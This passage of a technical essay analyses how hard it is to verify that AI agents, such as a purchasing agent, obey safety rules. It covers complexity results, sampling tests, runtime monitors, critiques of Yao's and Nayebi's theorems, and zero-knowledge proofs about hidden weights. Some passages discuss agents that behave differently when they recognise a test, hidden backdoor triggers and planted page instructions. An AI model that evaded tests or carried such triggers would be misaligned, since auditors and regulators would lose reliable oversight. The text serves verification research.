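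A regulator may tolerate a small violation probability and ask only whether $p$ is at least some threshold $\theta$. This question is harder to answer exactly, because one bad run no longer settles it and the checker has to count violating runs. The relevant class is PP, which contains problems of the form "do more than half of the possible computations accept?" and includes both NP and coNP. Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* that deciding whether a fixed plan reaches a goal with probability at least $\theta$ is PP-complete. If the plan is the agent and the goal is a violation, this is the regulator's question. Their proof uses essentially the formula agent, for which $p \ge 1/2$ exactly when at least half of all patterns satisfy $\varphi$. The result also covers agents that make random choices, provided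 that a compact circuit describes them and they stop after polynomially many steps.

The question is harder still when the shop is dishonest, because the shop chooses the page deliberately while the agent's choice of words remains random. A regulator might then ask whether any page raises $p$ to $\theta$ or more. This has the form of E-MAJSAT, which asks whether one can set some of a formula's variables so that most settings of the rest satisfy it. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk introduced this problem in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* and proved it complete for $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$, the class of problems that can be solved by guessing an answer and checking it with a PP computation.

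A developer might also ask whether a safe agent is possible at all in a given environment. If the agent can respond to each observation as it arrives, the question reads

$$\forall o_0\ \exists a_1\ \forall o_1\ \exists a_2\ \forall o_2\ \cdots\ \exists a_H\ \forall o_H:\ \text{no violation}.$$

For every instruction there must be a first action such that, whatever the environment returns, there is a second action, and so on up to the horizon. Deciding whether statements with alternating quantifiers like this are true is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. If the developer has to fix a compact policy in advance, the question becomes whether some policy works for all sequences of observations, which has only one alternation.

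The table assumes that the horizon is polynomial and that each step takes polynomial time, except where it states otherwise.

| Question | Complexity | Source or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does one run with fixed inputs comply? | polynomial time | replay it with the monitor |
| Does every run comply? | coNP-complete | the formula agent; one bad run refutes compliance |
| Can one pass through a ReLU network give a forbidden output? | NP-complete | *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* |
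| Is $p$ at least $\theta$? | PP-complete | Goldsmith and colleagues |
| Does some web page push $p$ to at least $\theta$? | $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$-complete | the form of E-MAJSAT, from Littman and colleagues |
| Does some compact policy never violate the rule? | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | "some policy, all observations": one alternation |
| Does some compact policy comply with probability at least $\theta$? | $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$-complete | Goldsmith and colleagues |
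| Does any policy, however large, do so? | PSPACE-complete | Goldsmith and colleagues, citing earlier work by Littman |
| Is $p$ at least $\theta$ with no horizon, for a compact finite-state agent? | PSPACE-complete | Goldsmith and colleagues |
| Does one program comply for $T$ steps, with $T$ in binary? | complete for exponential time | Pérez-Acle |

The classes contain one another in the order

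$$\mathrm{P} \subseteq \mathrm{coNP} \subseteq \mathrm{PP} \subseteq \mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}} \subseteq \mathrm{PSPACE} \subseteq \mathrm{EXP},$$

where P is polynomial time and EXP is exponential time. P is strictly smaller than EXP, so at least one of these steps is a real increase in difficulty. Nearly all researchers believe that the first one already is.

The difficulty depends on how the input describes the environment. The planning results apply to compact descriptions, in which $n$ true-or-false variables stand for $2^n$ states. If the input instead lists every state, Goldsmith and colleagues report that both computing whether $p$ reaches $\theta$ and deciding whether a good enough policy exists take polynomial time. This is little help for a language model, because an agent that reads 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has $10^{500{,}000}$ possible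 inputs, which is too many to list.

All these results describe how the computation needed for checking grows across a family of agents, and they don't determine how hard any one agent is to check. For example, engineers routinely unroll the steps of a chip design into one large formula, and a solver can often process it quickly.

### Does coNP-completeness make AI safety impossible?

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) treats coNP-completeness as one of five mathematical proofs that safe, highly capable AI is unattainable. The proof reverses the roles in the formula agent. The policy is safe on the inputs that make a formula true, so it is safe on every input exactly when the formula is a tautology.

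The central claim is correct and standard with one change to its assumptions. Yao assumes that an architecture can implement any yes-or-no function on any set of $m$ inputs, but the proof needs a policy that evaluates a formula on all $2^m$ inputs of $m$ bits. A set of $m$ inputs covers only formulas with about $\log_2 m$ variables, which are small enough that a checker can quickly try all $m$ cases. The proof works if the assumption is instead that the architecture can evaluate any Boolean formula of moderate size, which neural networks can do.

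The paper also claims that checking remains hard even if some errors are tolerated. The proof covers only tolerances below $2^{-m}$. When all $m$-bit inputs are equally likely, a single bad input already has probability $2^{-m}$, so such a tolerance permits no bad inputs. Yao argues that high-stakes uses require an error rate of at most $10^{-9}$, and that this falls in the hard range for any sufficiently complex system. But the range shrinks as $m$ grows, and it includes $10^{-9}$ only up to $m = 29$. At that size there are about 537 million inputs, and a computer can often try them all. For larger $m$, determining exactly whether the error rate exceeds $10^{-9}$ is a counting problem like the threshold question above. That problem is still hard in the worst case, but the paper's proof does not cover it, and sampling can give approximate answers.

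Yao answers the objection that worst cases may be rare in practice by arguing that they are the ones that matter, because capable systems search for edge cases and may behave well in tests while hiding other aims. This is a good reason to require an agent to comply even on the worst input, but coNP-completeness is about the agent that is hardest to check. A purchasing agent whose payments all pass through a simple blocker can be proved safe on every input with a short invariant. A developer who wants approval can choose to build that kind of agent.

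The worry is more serious when someone has planted a trigger meant to be hard to find. Yao also has a theorem for this case, based on a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. The policy is catastrophic whenever the first bit of the function's output is 1, which happens on about half of all inputs, so a tester who tries ten random inputs will miss it only about once in a thousand attempts. Hiding the trigger would require a much rarer condition, such as a hundred output bits all being 1.

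### Giving up exactness

A sound approximation never underestimates the danger, though it may overestimate it. Engineers already use such approximations to verify neural-network controllers. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) discusses systems such as ACAS Xu, which helps aircraft avoid collisions. The aircraft's motion is continuous and non-linear, and for systems like this, safety is undecidable even over a fixed time horizon. The method therefore computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach within the horizon. If that set contains no forbidden state, the system is safe, but if it does contain one, the check is inconclusive because the system may not be able to reach that state.

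The drawback is that some safe systems fail the check. Pérez-Acle measured this on all deterministic models with three, four and five states, using a crude test that accepts a model only if no forbidden operation appears anywhere in it. The test never accepted an unsafe model. It accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) presents a sound approximation for agents that use tools. Its monitor intercepts tool calls and enforces rules that depend on fallible classifiers, such as a detector of personal data. Before each risky call, the monitor computes an upper bound on the probability that the call would break the rule, given what the agent has done so far, and blocks the call if the bound is too high.

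In their example, an agent removes sensitive data from file A, merges the result with file B and sends it to an outside company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B is sensitive with probability 0.2, and the removal tool fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, the chance of a leak is

$$0.09 + 0.2 - 0.09 \times 0.2 = 27.2\%.$$

But nobody knows that they are independent. The tool might fail whenever A is sensitive, which raises the first term from 0.09 to 0.1. These failures might also never coincide with B being sensitive, which removes the overlap. The worst-case probability is then $0.1 + 0.2 = 30\%$. A monitor that blocks at 30% would stop the transfer, while one that assumes independence would let it through.

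Finding the worst case exactly means assigning a probability to every combination of true and false facts, and 50 facts have $2^{50}$ combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues keep only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts, which takes a table with 1,326 entries. They first rewrite the policy so that every derived fact depends on at most two others, which lets them write each rule as a linear equation in the table's entries. A standard optimization method then finds the highest violation probability among all valid tables. This maximum is never too low, because every real probability distribution produces a valid table. It can be too high, because some valid tables match no real distribution.

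The tests used 197 recorded sequences of shell commands and 377 recorded agent runs, leaving out cases too large for the exact calculation. At blocking thresholds of 20%, 50% and 80%, the method stopped every transfer whose exact worst-case risk was too high. Even in the least accurate setting, 98.3% of its blocks were justified. Random simulation that assumed independence caught only 60% to 70% of the risky shell sequences. The new method took an average of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per case. These results show how closely the method approximates the exact calculation, but not how many real leaks it would prevent, because the classifier and tool error rates were randomly generated.

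The monitor becomes less precise as runs get longer. Suppose the purchasing agent merges 50 files into one message, and each file has a 2% chance of containing personal data. If the files are independent, the message contains personal data with probability $1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$. With no information about how the files are related, the worst case is $50 \times 2\% = 100\%$, and the monitor has to block the message at any threshold. Solko-Breslin and colleagues report this drift towards 100% as their main limitation. A better approximation would not help, because the exact worst case is also 100%. To keep the worst case below 5% for 50 files, each file's probability would have to be below 0.1%.

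The bound also applies only to the run being monitored and does not estimate $p$ over all the agent's runs. It assumes that attackers cannot change the classifiers' error rates and that someone has described in advance what each tool does to the data. The second assumption is hard to satisfy for agents that write their own scripts. Knowing about correlations can tighten the bound. For two files, each sensitive with probability 50%, the worst case falls from 100% to 75% once the monitor knows that their sensitivity is not negatively correlated. An outside verifier would then also need evidence about the correlation.

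## Testing by random sampling, and what the polynomial-time theorem shows

Random testing takes less computation than exact checking because it only estimates how often an agent violates a rule. A tester runs the agent $N$ times on randomly drawn tasks, applies the monitor to each run and counts the violations. Nayebi's theorem about efficient safety checks relies on this method, so it has the same limits.

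### How many clean runs it takes

Suppose each run violates the payment rule with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that all $N$ runs comply is

$$(1-p)^N \le e^{-pN}.$$

If all $N$ runs comply, the tester can rule out every $p$ that would have made this outcome less than 5% likely. Setting $e^{-pN} = 0.05$ gives $p = \ln 20 / N \approx 3/N$, so the tester can state with 95% confidence that $p$ is below about $3/N$.

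Showing with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a violation. For the purchasing agent, which takes up to 50 steps per run, that means up to 1.5 million calls to the language model. Raising the confidence to 99% takes about 46,000 runs without a violation. If one violation turns up, the tester needs about 47,000 runs in total to show the same bound with 95% confidence.

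OpenAI's ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in every test case that involved a financial transaction. If there were 100 independent cases, this result would only show that the failure rate is below about 3%.

The 95% measures how reliable the test is, not how safe the agent is. An agent with $p$ = 1 in 10,000 still has a 5% chance of producing 30,000 clean runs. A developer who collected 20 samples of 30,000 runs from this agent would have a 64% chance of getting at least one clean sample to report. The tester therefore has to fix the number of runs in advance and count all of them.

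### Independent runs and realistic inputs

A tester can easily lose independence between runs by reusing pages. Suppose a tester collects 300 shop pages and runs the agent 100 times on each, for 30,000 runs in total. The countdown defect depends only on the page, so 100 runs on one page reveal no more about it than one run does. If one page in a thousand has a timer, there is a 74% chance that none of the 300 pages has one, in which case all 30,000 runs miss the defect. With a fresh page for each run, the chance of missing it would be about one in ten trillion.

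An agent that keeps notes between runs also breaks independence, because a warning it wrote down in run 1 can change what it does in run 2. The tester has to reset the agent before each run or treat the whole series as one long run. Events within a single run can still be correlated in any way, since each run contributes only one yes-or-no result. Solko-Breslin and colleagues address correlations between uncertain facts within a run.

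The value of $p$ also depends on how the test draws its instructions and pages. Let $d$ be the largest difference between the probability that an event has in the test and the probability it has in real use. Then

$$p_{\text{real}} \le p_{\text{test}} + d.$$

If no test page has a countdown timer and one real page in a thousand does, $d$ is at least 0.001. Even if the test shows that $p_{\text{test}}$ is below 0.0001, the tester can conclude only that $p_{\text{real}}$ is below $0.0001 + d$, which is at least 0.0011. More clean runs would not reduce $d$. If the agent can recognise a test and behaves differently in one, $d$ may be close to 1. No fixed distribution describes a dishonest shop's pages.

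### Looking for rare violations

Rare-event methods make unusual situations common in the test and then correct the estimate to account for this. Suppose timers appear on one page in a thousand and the agent pays without approval on 10% of those pages, so $p$ is 1 in 10,000. A tester who suspects timers can put them on half of the test pages. Each run then has a 5% chance of a violation, and 59 runs have a 95% chance of revealing at least one. To estimate $p$, the tester gives each violation on a timer page a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$.

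This is excellent for finding defects that someone has thought of. But only about 30 of the 59 runs use ordinary pages, and 30 clean runs only show that the violation rate on those pages is below about 10%. Showing that the overall rate is below 1 in 10,000 still takes roughly 30,000 runs on ordinary pages.

Another method is splitting, in which the tester saves a run when it reaches a dangerous point, such as an open payment form with no approval, and continues it many times with fresh random choices. This works only if the tester can save and restart the environment. Continuations of the same saved run share a history, so they don't count as independent runs in the $3/N$ bound.

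A model of the environment can give a bound even if no violation ever occurs. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) groups the possible histories into states and works with the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Let $V_k(s)$ be the highest probability with which any permitted behaviour can reach an unsafe state within $k$ steps. It is 1 if $s$ is already unsafe. Otherwise $V_0(s) = 0$, and

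$$V_k(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{k-1}(s').$$

Taking the maximum over actions makes the bound independent of the agent's weights. The true probabilities are unknown, so the method estimates them from data and allows for error by moving up to $\beta/2$ of probability mass from the safest next states to the most dangerous ones.

For the purchasing agent, "pay" would have to be excluded from the permitted actions until approval arrives, or the bound would be 100%. The remaining risk might be a "continue" button that places the order. Even if this never happened in the data, a margin of $\beta/2 = 0.001$ at each step allows a violation probability of $1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%$ over 50 steps. Getting that probability below 1 in 10,000 would require a margin of about two in a million. The recursion also assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action.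 This fails if the shop's responses depend on earlier visits that the state doesn't record.

### Nayebi's Proposition 5

Nayebi stated the finite-horizon theorem as Proposition 5 in July 2025. The newest version, published in workshop proceedings in February 2026, contains the same proposition and refers readers to the appendix of an extended version for the proofs. The proof examined here is from the July 2025 text.

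The proposition sets up the problem as follows:

- The input is a pair $\langle A, E \rangle$, which encodes an agent $A$ and its environment $E$. Its length is $n$.
- There are two privacy parameters, $0 < \varepsilon \le 1$ and $0 < \delta < 1/2$.
- The verifier chooses a horizon $H$ that is at most polynomial in $n$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $\log(1/\delta)$.
- The forbidden behaviour $B$ is anything that violates Nayebi's definition of corrigibility. The definition requires, among other things, that an agent shut down on request and not interfere with its off-switch.
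- A differentially private mechanism, which adds random noise, answers each statistical query about the runs.

The set of safe pairs is

$$\mathsf{SAFE} = \{\langle A, E\rangle : \Pr[A \text{ in } E \text{ triggers } B \text{ within } H \text{ steps}] = 0\}.$$

According to the proposition, this set lies in both BPP and SZK, and the verifier's running time is polynomial in $n$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $\log(1/\delta)$.

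BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3 on every input. Repeating the algorithm and taking the majority answer makes the error as small as desired.

SZK is the class of problems with a statistical zero-knowledge proof. In such a proof, an honest prover convinces the verifier when the answer is yes. When the answer is no, even a prover with unlimited computing power has at most a small chance of convincing the verifier. When the answer is yes, an efficient program called a simulator can also use the input alone to generate conversations that are statistically almost indistinguishable from real ones. The verifier therefore learns nothing from the conversation that it could not have generated itself.

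The proof describes a test with four steps:

1. Run the agent in its environment for $H$ steps, and record 1 if $B$ occurs and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Add Laplace noise, a random number with mean zero and variance $2/\varepsilon^2$.
3. Repeat this $N$ times, with $N$ proportional to $\varepsilon^{-2}\log(2/\delta)$, and take the average $\hat p$.
4. Output "SAFE" if $\hat p < 1/4$.

Nayebi uses a tail bound to show that $\hat p$ is within 1/2 of $p$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Each run takes at most $H$ simulator steps, so the test takes polynomial time, and Nayebi concludes that SAFE is in BPP. Nayebi also argues that SAFE is in SZK because the verifier can carry out this test alone.

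Nothing in the argument depends on corrigibility in particular, so $B$ can just as well be an unapproved payment.

### Sampling cannot tell zero from almost zero

An agent belongs to SAFE only if $p$ is exactly zero, but the test accepts many agents with a positive $p$. The purchasing agent with the countdown defect has $p = 0.001$, far below the threshold of 1/4. More runs bring $\hat p$ closer to 0.001 and make acceptance more certain.

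A better sampling test would not solve this. Because of the agent with a Boolean formula inside, a BPP algorithm for SAFE would give every problem in NP an efficient randomised algorithm, which nearly all researchers believe is impossible. Membership of SAFE in SZK would be almost as surprising, because it would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes above NP that researchers expect to be infinite. Proposition 5 as stated is therefore almost certainly false, not just unproven.

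The argument does work under a gap promise, meaning that every agent has either $p = 0$ or $p \ge \theta$ for a fixed threshold $\theta$. The tester runs the agent $\ln(1/\delta)/\theta$ times without noise and accepts if none of the runs contains a violation. A compliant agent always passes, and an agent with $p \ge \theta$ passes with probability at most $\delta$. The test takes polynomial time if $1/\theta$ is at most polynomial in $n$ and each step of the agent and the environment takes polynomial time.

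In general, nobody can confirm the promise without solving the original problem. The promise would hold automatically if a run used very few random choices. With 13 coin flips, for example, $p$ is a multiple of $1/8{,}192$, but then the tester can try all 8,192 cases. A language model makes far more than 13 random choices in a single run. Without the promise, the same clean sample still supports the statement that $p$ is below $\theta$, which may be enough for a regulator.

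### Repairing the constants

The proof also has an error that is easier to fix. Knowing that $\hat p$ is within 1/2 of $p$ does not justify a threshold of 1/4. That bound would allow the test to reject a perfectly compliant agent, with $\hat p = 0.4$, or accept an agent that violates the rule in 70% of its runs, with $\hat p = 0.2$.

The threshold should be $\theta/2$, and the estimate should be within $\theta/2$ of $p$. A compliant agent then has $\hat p < \theta/2$ and passes, while an agent with $p \ge \theta$ has $\hat p > \theta/2$ and fails. With Laplace noise on every run, a standard Chernoff argument shows that

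$$N \ge \frac{20 \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2\theta^2}$$

runs are enough to keep the probability of each kind of error below $\delta$. Nayebi's threshold of 1/4 corresponds to $\theta = 1/2$ and a tolerance of 1/4. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this version takes 240 runs.

But a test with $\theta = 1/2$ only guards against agents that misbehave at least half the time. An agent that pays without approval in one run out of five would pass the 240-run test about 70% of the time. A useful threshold is much lower, and at that threshold noise greatly increases the number of runs needed, because $N$ grows with $1/\theta^2$ instead of $1/\theta$.

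If one trusted party holds all the results, it can add noise once to the total number of violations. With $\varepsilon = 1$, it can accept the agent when the noisy total is below 2.3. The table gives approximate numbers of runs that keep each kind of error at or below 5%.

| Threshold $\theta$ | No noise | Noise added once to the total | Noise added to every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 700 | 600,000 |
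| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7,000 | 60 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 70,000 | 6 billion |

Protecting privacy is therefore feasible if someone trustworthy can hold the unprotected results. If each user has to add noise before sending a result, testing for rare violations becomes impractical.

### The environment has to be a program

The input $\langle A, E \rangle$ includes the environment as well as the agent, and the running-time argument counts simulator steps. For the purchasing agent, the verifier would need code that behaves like the shops, the payment service and the person who approves purchases. The test measures $p$ in the simulation, so the difference $d$ between simulation and reality still applies. Testing on live shops needs no simulation, but it places real orders, and the tester can't restore a shop to its earlier state.

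The result also covers only the environment in the input, and a shop that plants instructions on its pages is a different environment.

The forbidden behaviour must also be recognisable within $H$ steps. An unapproved payment meets this condition, but a breach of Nayebi's rule about sub-agents may not, because that rule has no fixed horizon.

### Noise protects users, not weights

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect a published result. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two data sets that differ in one person's record. A mechanism $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

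$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Suppose each test run uses a different customer's purchase history. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, changing one customer's history can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most $e \approx 2.7$.

Proposition 5 allows three kinds of privacy protection. In central differential privacy, a trusted party collects the results and adds noise. In local differential privacy, each user adds noise before sending anything. Distributional privacy aims to reveal little about the sample beyond what the population it came from would reveal.

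If the same customer's history appears in several runs, the privacy losses add up. With noise of $\varepsilon = 1$ on each of ten runs, the guarantee weakens to $\varepsilon = 10$, which allows that history to change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 22,000. Monthly audits that reuse the same histories have the same effect. The tester can prevent this by using each history only once, or by setting a total privacy budget and adding more noise to stay within it.

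None of this protects the model, because every run uses the same weights. Changing them can change all $N$ outcomes, and noise sized for one customer doesn't hide a change that large. A useful test can't hide the weights in this sense. If it treated them as a single record with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, and accepted a safe agent with probability 95%, it would accept any other agent, including one that never asks for approval, with probability at least $0.95/e \approx 35\%$. To accept safe agents 95% of the time and unsafe ones only 5% of the time, the test needs $\varepsilon \ge \ln 19 \approx 2.9$ with respect to the weights.

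The privacy step also conflicts with the zero-knowledge step. Noise protects customers from the verifier only if someone else runs the agent and sends the verifier noisy results. But in the zero-knowledge step, the verifier runs the agent itself and sees each result before any noise is added.

### A zero-knowledge proof with nothing to hide

Nayebi argues that SAFE is in SZK because the verifier can decide membership alone. In the protocol, the prover sends no messages, and the verifier publishes its random choices and reruns the test locally. A simulator can produce the same kind of transcript by drawing fresh random choices, so the transcript reveals nothing new.

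This reasoning applies to any problem in BPP, including the gap version of SAFE. The proof cites a theorem of Goldreich and Krawczyk as a way to compile such protocols, but the theorem is a limit on them, and the argument doesn't need it. The protocol has a constant number of rounds because the prover never sends anything.

But zero knowledge only concerns what the verifier learns beyond the input. Here the input is $\langle A, E \rangle$, which includes the agent's full code and weights. The verifier needs all of it to run the test, and the simulator gets it too, so the prover has no secrets for the protocol to protect.

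A developer who wants to keep the weights secret has to replace them in the public input with a commitment. A verifier with just the commitment cannot run the agent, so the prover has to send something more, and Proposition 5 doesn't show how to do this without revealing the weights. The proof therefore doesn't support Nayebi's description, in the 2026 version, of the check as revealing only whether the agent is safe while keeping model weights and user data hidden.

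### What survives

With these corrections, the proposition becomes:

A randomised polynomial-time test can distinguish $p = 0$ from $p \ge \theta$, given code for an agent and its environment, a polynomial horizon, and a threshold $\theta$ of at least $1/\mathrm{poly}(n)$. Anyone with the code can run the test without help from a prover.

This is a useful result for an auditor with full access to the agent, and it doesn't depend on how the agent works inside.

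Nayebi's later presentations of the work come nearest to a reply. In a January 2026 talk, Nayebi offered "probabilistic guarantees under repeated audits", which is closer to what sampling can provide, although the slides repeat that the check reveals only a single bit. In the blog post *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi also recommends verifying short horizons repeatedly and compares this to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

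Repeated audits can extend the horizon, but the remaining risk from each window adds up. Suppose an auditor divides an agent's 50,000 steps of work into 1,000 windows of 50. If the violation probability in each window is below 1 in 10,000, the total could be as high as 10%. To keep the total below 1 in 10,000, the auditor would have to show that the probability in each window is below 1 in 10 million, which takes about 30 million clean runs per window. Those runs also have to start from the situations the agent is in when the window begins.

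## Zero-knowledge proofs about a hidden model, and why the number of rounds matters

A regulator who holds only a commitment to the weights cannot run a sampling test, so the developer has to run it and prove that the agent passed. Zero-knowledge proofs make this possible, but they rely on some cryptographic assumptions and require a lot of computation.

### Commitments

To commit to weights $w$, the developer picks a random string $r$, computes $c = \mathrm{Com}(w; r)$ and publishes $c$. To open the commitment, the developer would publish $w$ and $r$, and anyone could recompute $c$ and compare. A commitment scheme needs two properties:

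- **Hiding:** $c$ gives the verifier no usable information about $w$.
- **Binding:** the developer cannot find different weights $w'$ and a string $r'$ that also open $c$.

The random string keeps the commitment from revealing the model. Without it, a competitor who suspected that the developer was using a particular public model could commit to that model and check whether the two commitments matched.

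Each property can hold absolutely or only against parties with limited computing power. Goldreich and Kahan (1996) note in *How To Construct Constant-Round Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems for NP* that no scheme can have both properties absolutely. If $c$ reveals nothing even to an observer with unlimited computing power, it must be consistent with every possible $w$, so a developer with unlimited computing power could find a way to open $c$ to a different $w$.

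They give a scheme of each kind for committing to a single bit $v$. One uses a one-way permutation $f$, which rearranges the strings of a given length and is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The sender picks a random $s$ and sends $f(s)$ together with $b(s) \oplus v$, where $b(s)$ is a bit that nobody can efficiently guess from $f(s)$, and $\oplus$ flips that bit if $v = 1$. Since $f(s)$ determines $s$, the commitment binds the sender absolutely, but it hides $v$ only as long as $f$ is hard to reverse.

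The other scheme uses a claw-free pair, two functions $f_0$ and $f_1$ whose outputs have the same distribution on random inputs. Nobody can efficiently find a "claw", meaning inputs $x$ and $y$ with $f_0(x) = f_1(y)$. To commit to a bit $v$, the sender picks a random $s$ and sends $f_v(s)$. This value is equally likely for either bit, so it reveals nothing about $v$, even to a receiver with unlimited computing power. To switch the bit from 0 to 1 later, the sender would need to find a claw.

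A commitment to billions of weights is usually only about 32 bytes long. There are far more possible sets of weights than 32-byte strings, so many sets open the same commitment. The commitment binds the developer to one set only because a second is hard to find.

### A small protocol, message by message

Goldreich and Kahan start from a protocol by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson about colouring graphs. Take four points with five lines between them: 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–1 and 1–3. The prover claims to know how to colour the points with three colours so that every line joins two different colours. One such colouring makes point 1 red, points 2 and 4 green, and point 3 blue. The protocol has three messages:

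1. The prover shuffles the colours at random, for example turning red into blue, green into red and blue into green. It then sends a separate commitment to the new colour of each point.
2. The verifier picks one of the five lines at random, for example 3–4, and sends its choice.
3. The prover opens the commitments for points 3 and 4, which turn out to be green and red.

The verifier accepts if both openings are valid and the colours differ. An honest prover always passes.

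Adding the line 2–4 joins every pair of the four points, so no valid colouring with three colours exists. Whatever colours a cheating prover commits to, at least one of the six lines joins two points of the same colour. The verifier picks such a line with probability at least 1/6, so the cheater passes with probability at most 5/6. On a graph with $|E|$ lines, the probability that a cheater passes a single repetition can be as high as $1 - 1/|E|$. For the six-line graph, the probability of passing all of 76 repetitions is below one in a million.

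The verifier of the five-line graph sees only two different colours in random order, which it could have made up. To turn this observation into a proof, cryptographers write a simulator, a program that produces the same kind of conversation without knowing the colouring. It works as follows:

1. It guesses a line, commits to two different random colours at its ends, and commits to arbitrary colours elsewhere.
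2. It runs the verifier's program on these commitments to find out which line the verifier picks.
3. If the guess was right, it opens the two commitments. If not, it resets the verifier's program and starts again with a new guess.

Resetting the program in this way is called rewinding. A malicious verifier may choose its line based on the commitments, but these hide the colours and so don't reveal which line the simulator guessed. The simulator therefore needs about five attempts on average.

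### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

As before, let $x$ be the public claim, $w$ its witness and $\mathcal R$ the relation between them. "Negligible" means smaller than $1/n^k$ for every fixed $k$ once the security parameter $n$ is large enough. A zero-knowledge proof needs three properties:

- **Completeness:** if $(x, w) \in \mathcal R$ and both parties follow the protocol, the verifier accepts, except with negligible probability.
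- **Soundness:** if $x$ has no witness, no prover can make the verifier accept, except with negligible probability.
- **Zero knowledge:** for every efficient verifier $V^*$, however it behaves, there is an efficient simulator $S$ such that, when $x$ is true,

$$\mathrm{View}_{V^*}\big[P(w) \leftrightarrow V^*(x)\big] \ \approx\ S(x).$$

The left-hand side is everything $V^*$ sees while talking to the real prover. The sign $\approx$ can mean that the two distributions are identical (perfect zero knowledge), almost identical (statistical) or impossible for an efficient program to tell apart (computational). The colouring protocol is only computationally zero-knowledge when its commitments hide only computationally. Someone who recorded the conversation and broke the commitments years later could then read the whole colouring.

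### The claim a developer needs to prove

The developer's claim is "I know weights $w$ and randomness $r$ that open this public commitment, and the check on $w$ accepts". As a relation, it reads

$$\mathcal R = \big\{\big((c, \varphi, H),\,(w, r)\big) \;:\; \mathrm{Com}(w; r) = c \ \text{ and } \ \mathrm{Check}_{\varphi, H}(w) = \text{accept}\big\}.$$

Here $\varphi$ is the rule, and $w$ includes the agent's prompts as well as its weights. Both conditions have to refer to the same $w$, because otherwise a developer could commit to the purchasing agent it sells but prove compliance for a program that never buys anything.

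Berrang and colleagues use a relation of this form for model checking. Their witness is a secret system and the randomness used to commit to it, and their public part includes a certificate that the system meets its specification. They warn that if only one system fits the certificate, anyone could work out the system from it, no matter how well the cryptography works.

The check depends on the developer's claim. If the claim covers a single run, the check recomputes the agent's 50 actions from the recorded observations and random choices, then applies the monitor. If it covers a sample, the check does the same for each run. If the claim is that every run complies, the check verifies a certificate, such as an invariant, which the developer may keep secret as part of the witness.

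These are NP claims, which means anyone with the witness could confirm them quickly. The regulator doesn't have the witness, so it needs a prover, unlike in the test on public code behind Nayebi's Proposition 5.

The NP form excludes some true claims. Deciding whether every run of an agent complies is coNP-complete, so researchers don't expect every compliant agent to have a short certificate. A zero-knowledge proof hides the certificate from the verifier, but the developer must still find one to prove that an agent complies.

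Three-colouring is NP-complete, so a computer can translate any claim of this kind into a graph, and the weights and randomness into a colouring of that graph. The small protocol therefore covers the purchasing agent in principle.

### Why the developer has to know the weights

Soundness alone is not enough when the commitment is short. Many sets of weights open the same 32-byte commitment $c$, and some of them almost certainly belong to an agent that complies. The statement "there are weights that open $c$ and pass the check" is then true even if the developer's own agent pays without approval, so a sound protocol may accept the statement.

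The developer therefore has to prove that it knows a witness, as well as that one exists. A protocol is a proof of knowledge if an efficient program, called an extractor, can obtain a witness from any prover that convinces the verifier. The extractor again relies on rewinding, this time of the prover. In the colouring protocol, it lets the prover send its commitments, asks about one line, resets the prover to just after it sent the commitments, and asks about another. After asking about every line, it has the full colouring. A developer who can pass must therefore have complying weights that open $c$, and binding makes it infeasible for these to differ from the committed weights.

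The extractor doesn't conflict with zero knowledge, because a real verifier cannot reset the developer's computers.

### Many messages or one broken simulator

Repeating the colouring protocol 76 times in sequence takes 228 messages, or 153 if the prover sends each new set of commitments with its previous answer. Larger claims need more repetitions, in proportion to the number of lines in the graph, so a graph with a billion lines needs about 14 billion repetitions to reach the same cheating probability.

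Running all the repetitions in parallel takes only three messages. The prover sends 76 sets of commitments, the verifier replies with 76 lines, and the prover opens 76 pairs. The protocol is just as sound, but the simulator no longer works. In the sequential version, it guesses one line at a time and needs about $5 \times 76 = 380$ attempts on the five-line graph. In the parallel version, it must guess all 76 lines correctly at once, which takes about $5^{76} \approx 10^{53}$ attempts.

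A cleverer simulator might have solved this, but Goldreich and Krawczyk, in *On the Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, proved that no simulator of the usual kind can. Their result concerns black-box simulators, which use the verifier's program only by sending it messages and reading its replies. It also concerns public-coin protocols, in which the honest verifier sends nothing but fresh random choices and keeps no secrets. They proved two theorems about protocols with negligible cheating probability and a black-box simulator:

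- A problem has a three-message protocol if and only if it is in BPP.
- A problem has a constant-round public-coin protocol if and only if it is in BPP.

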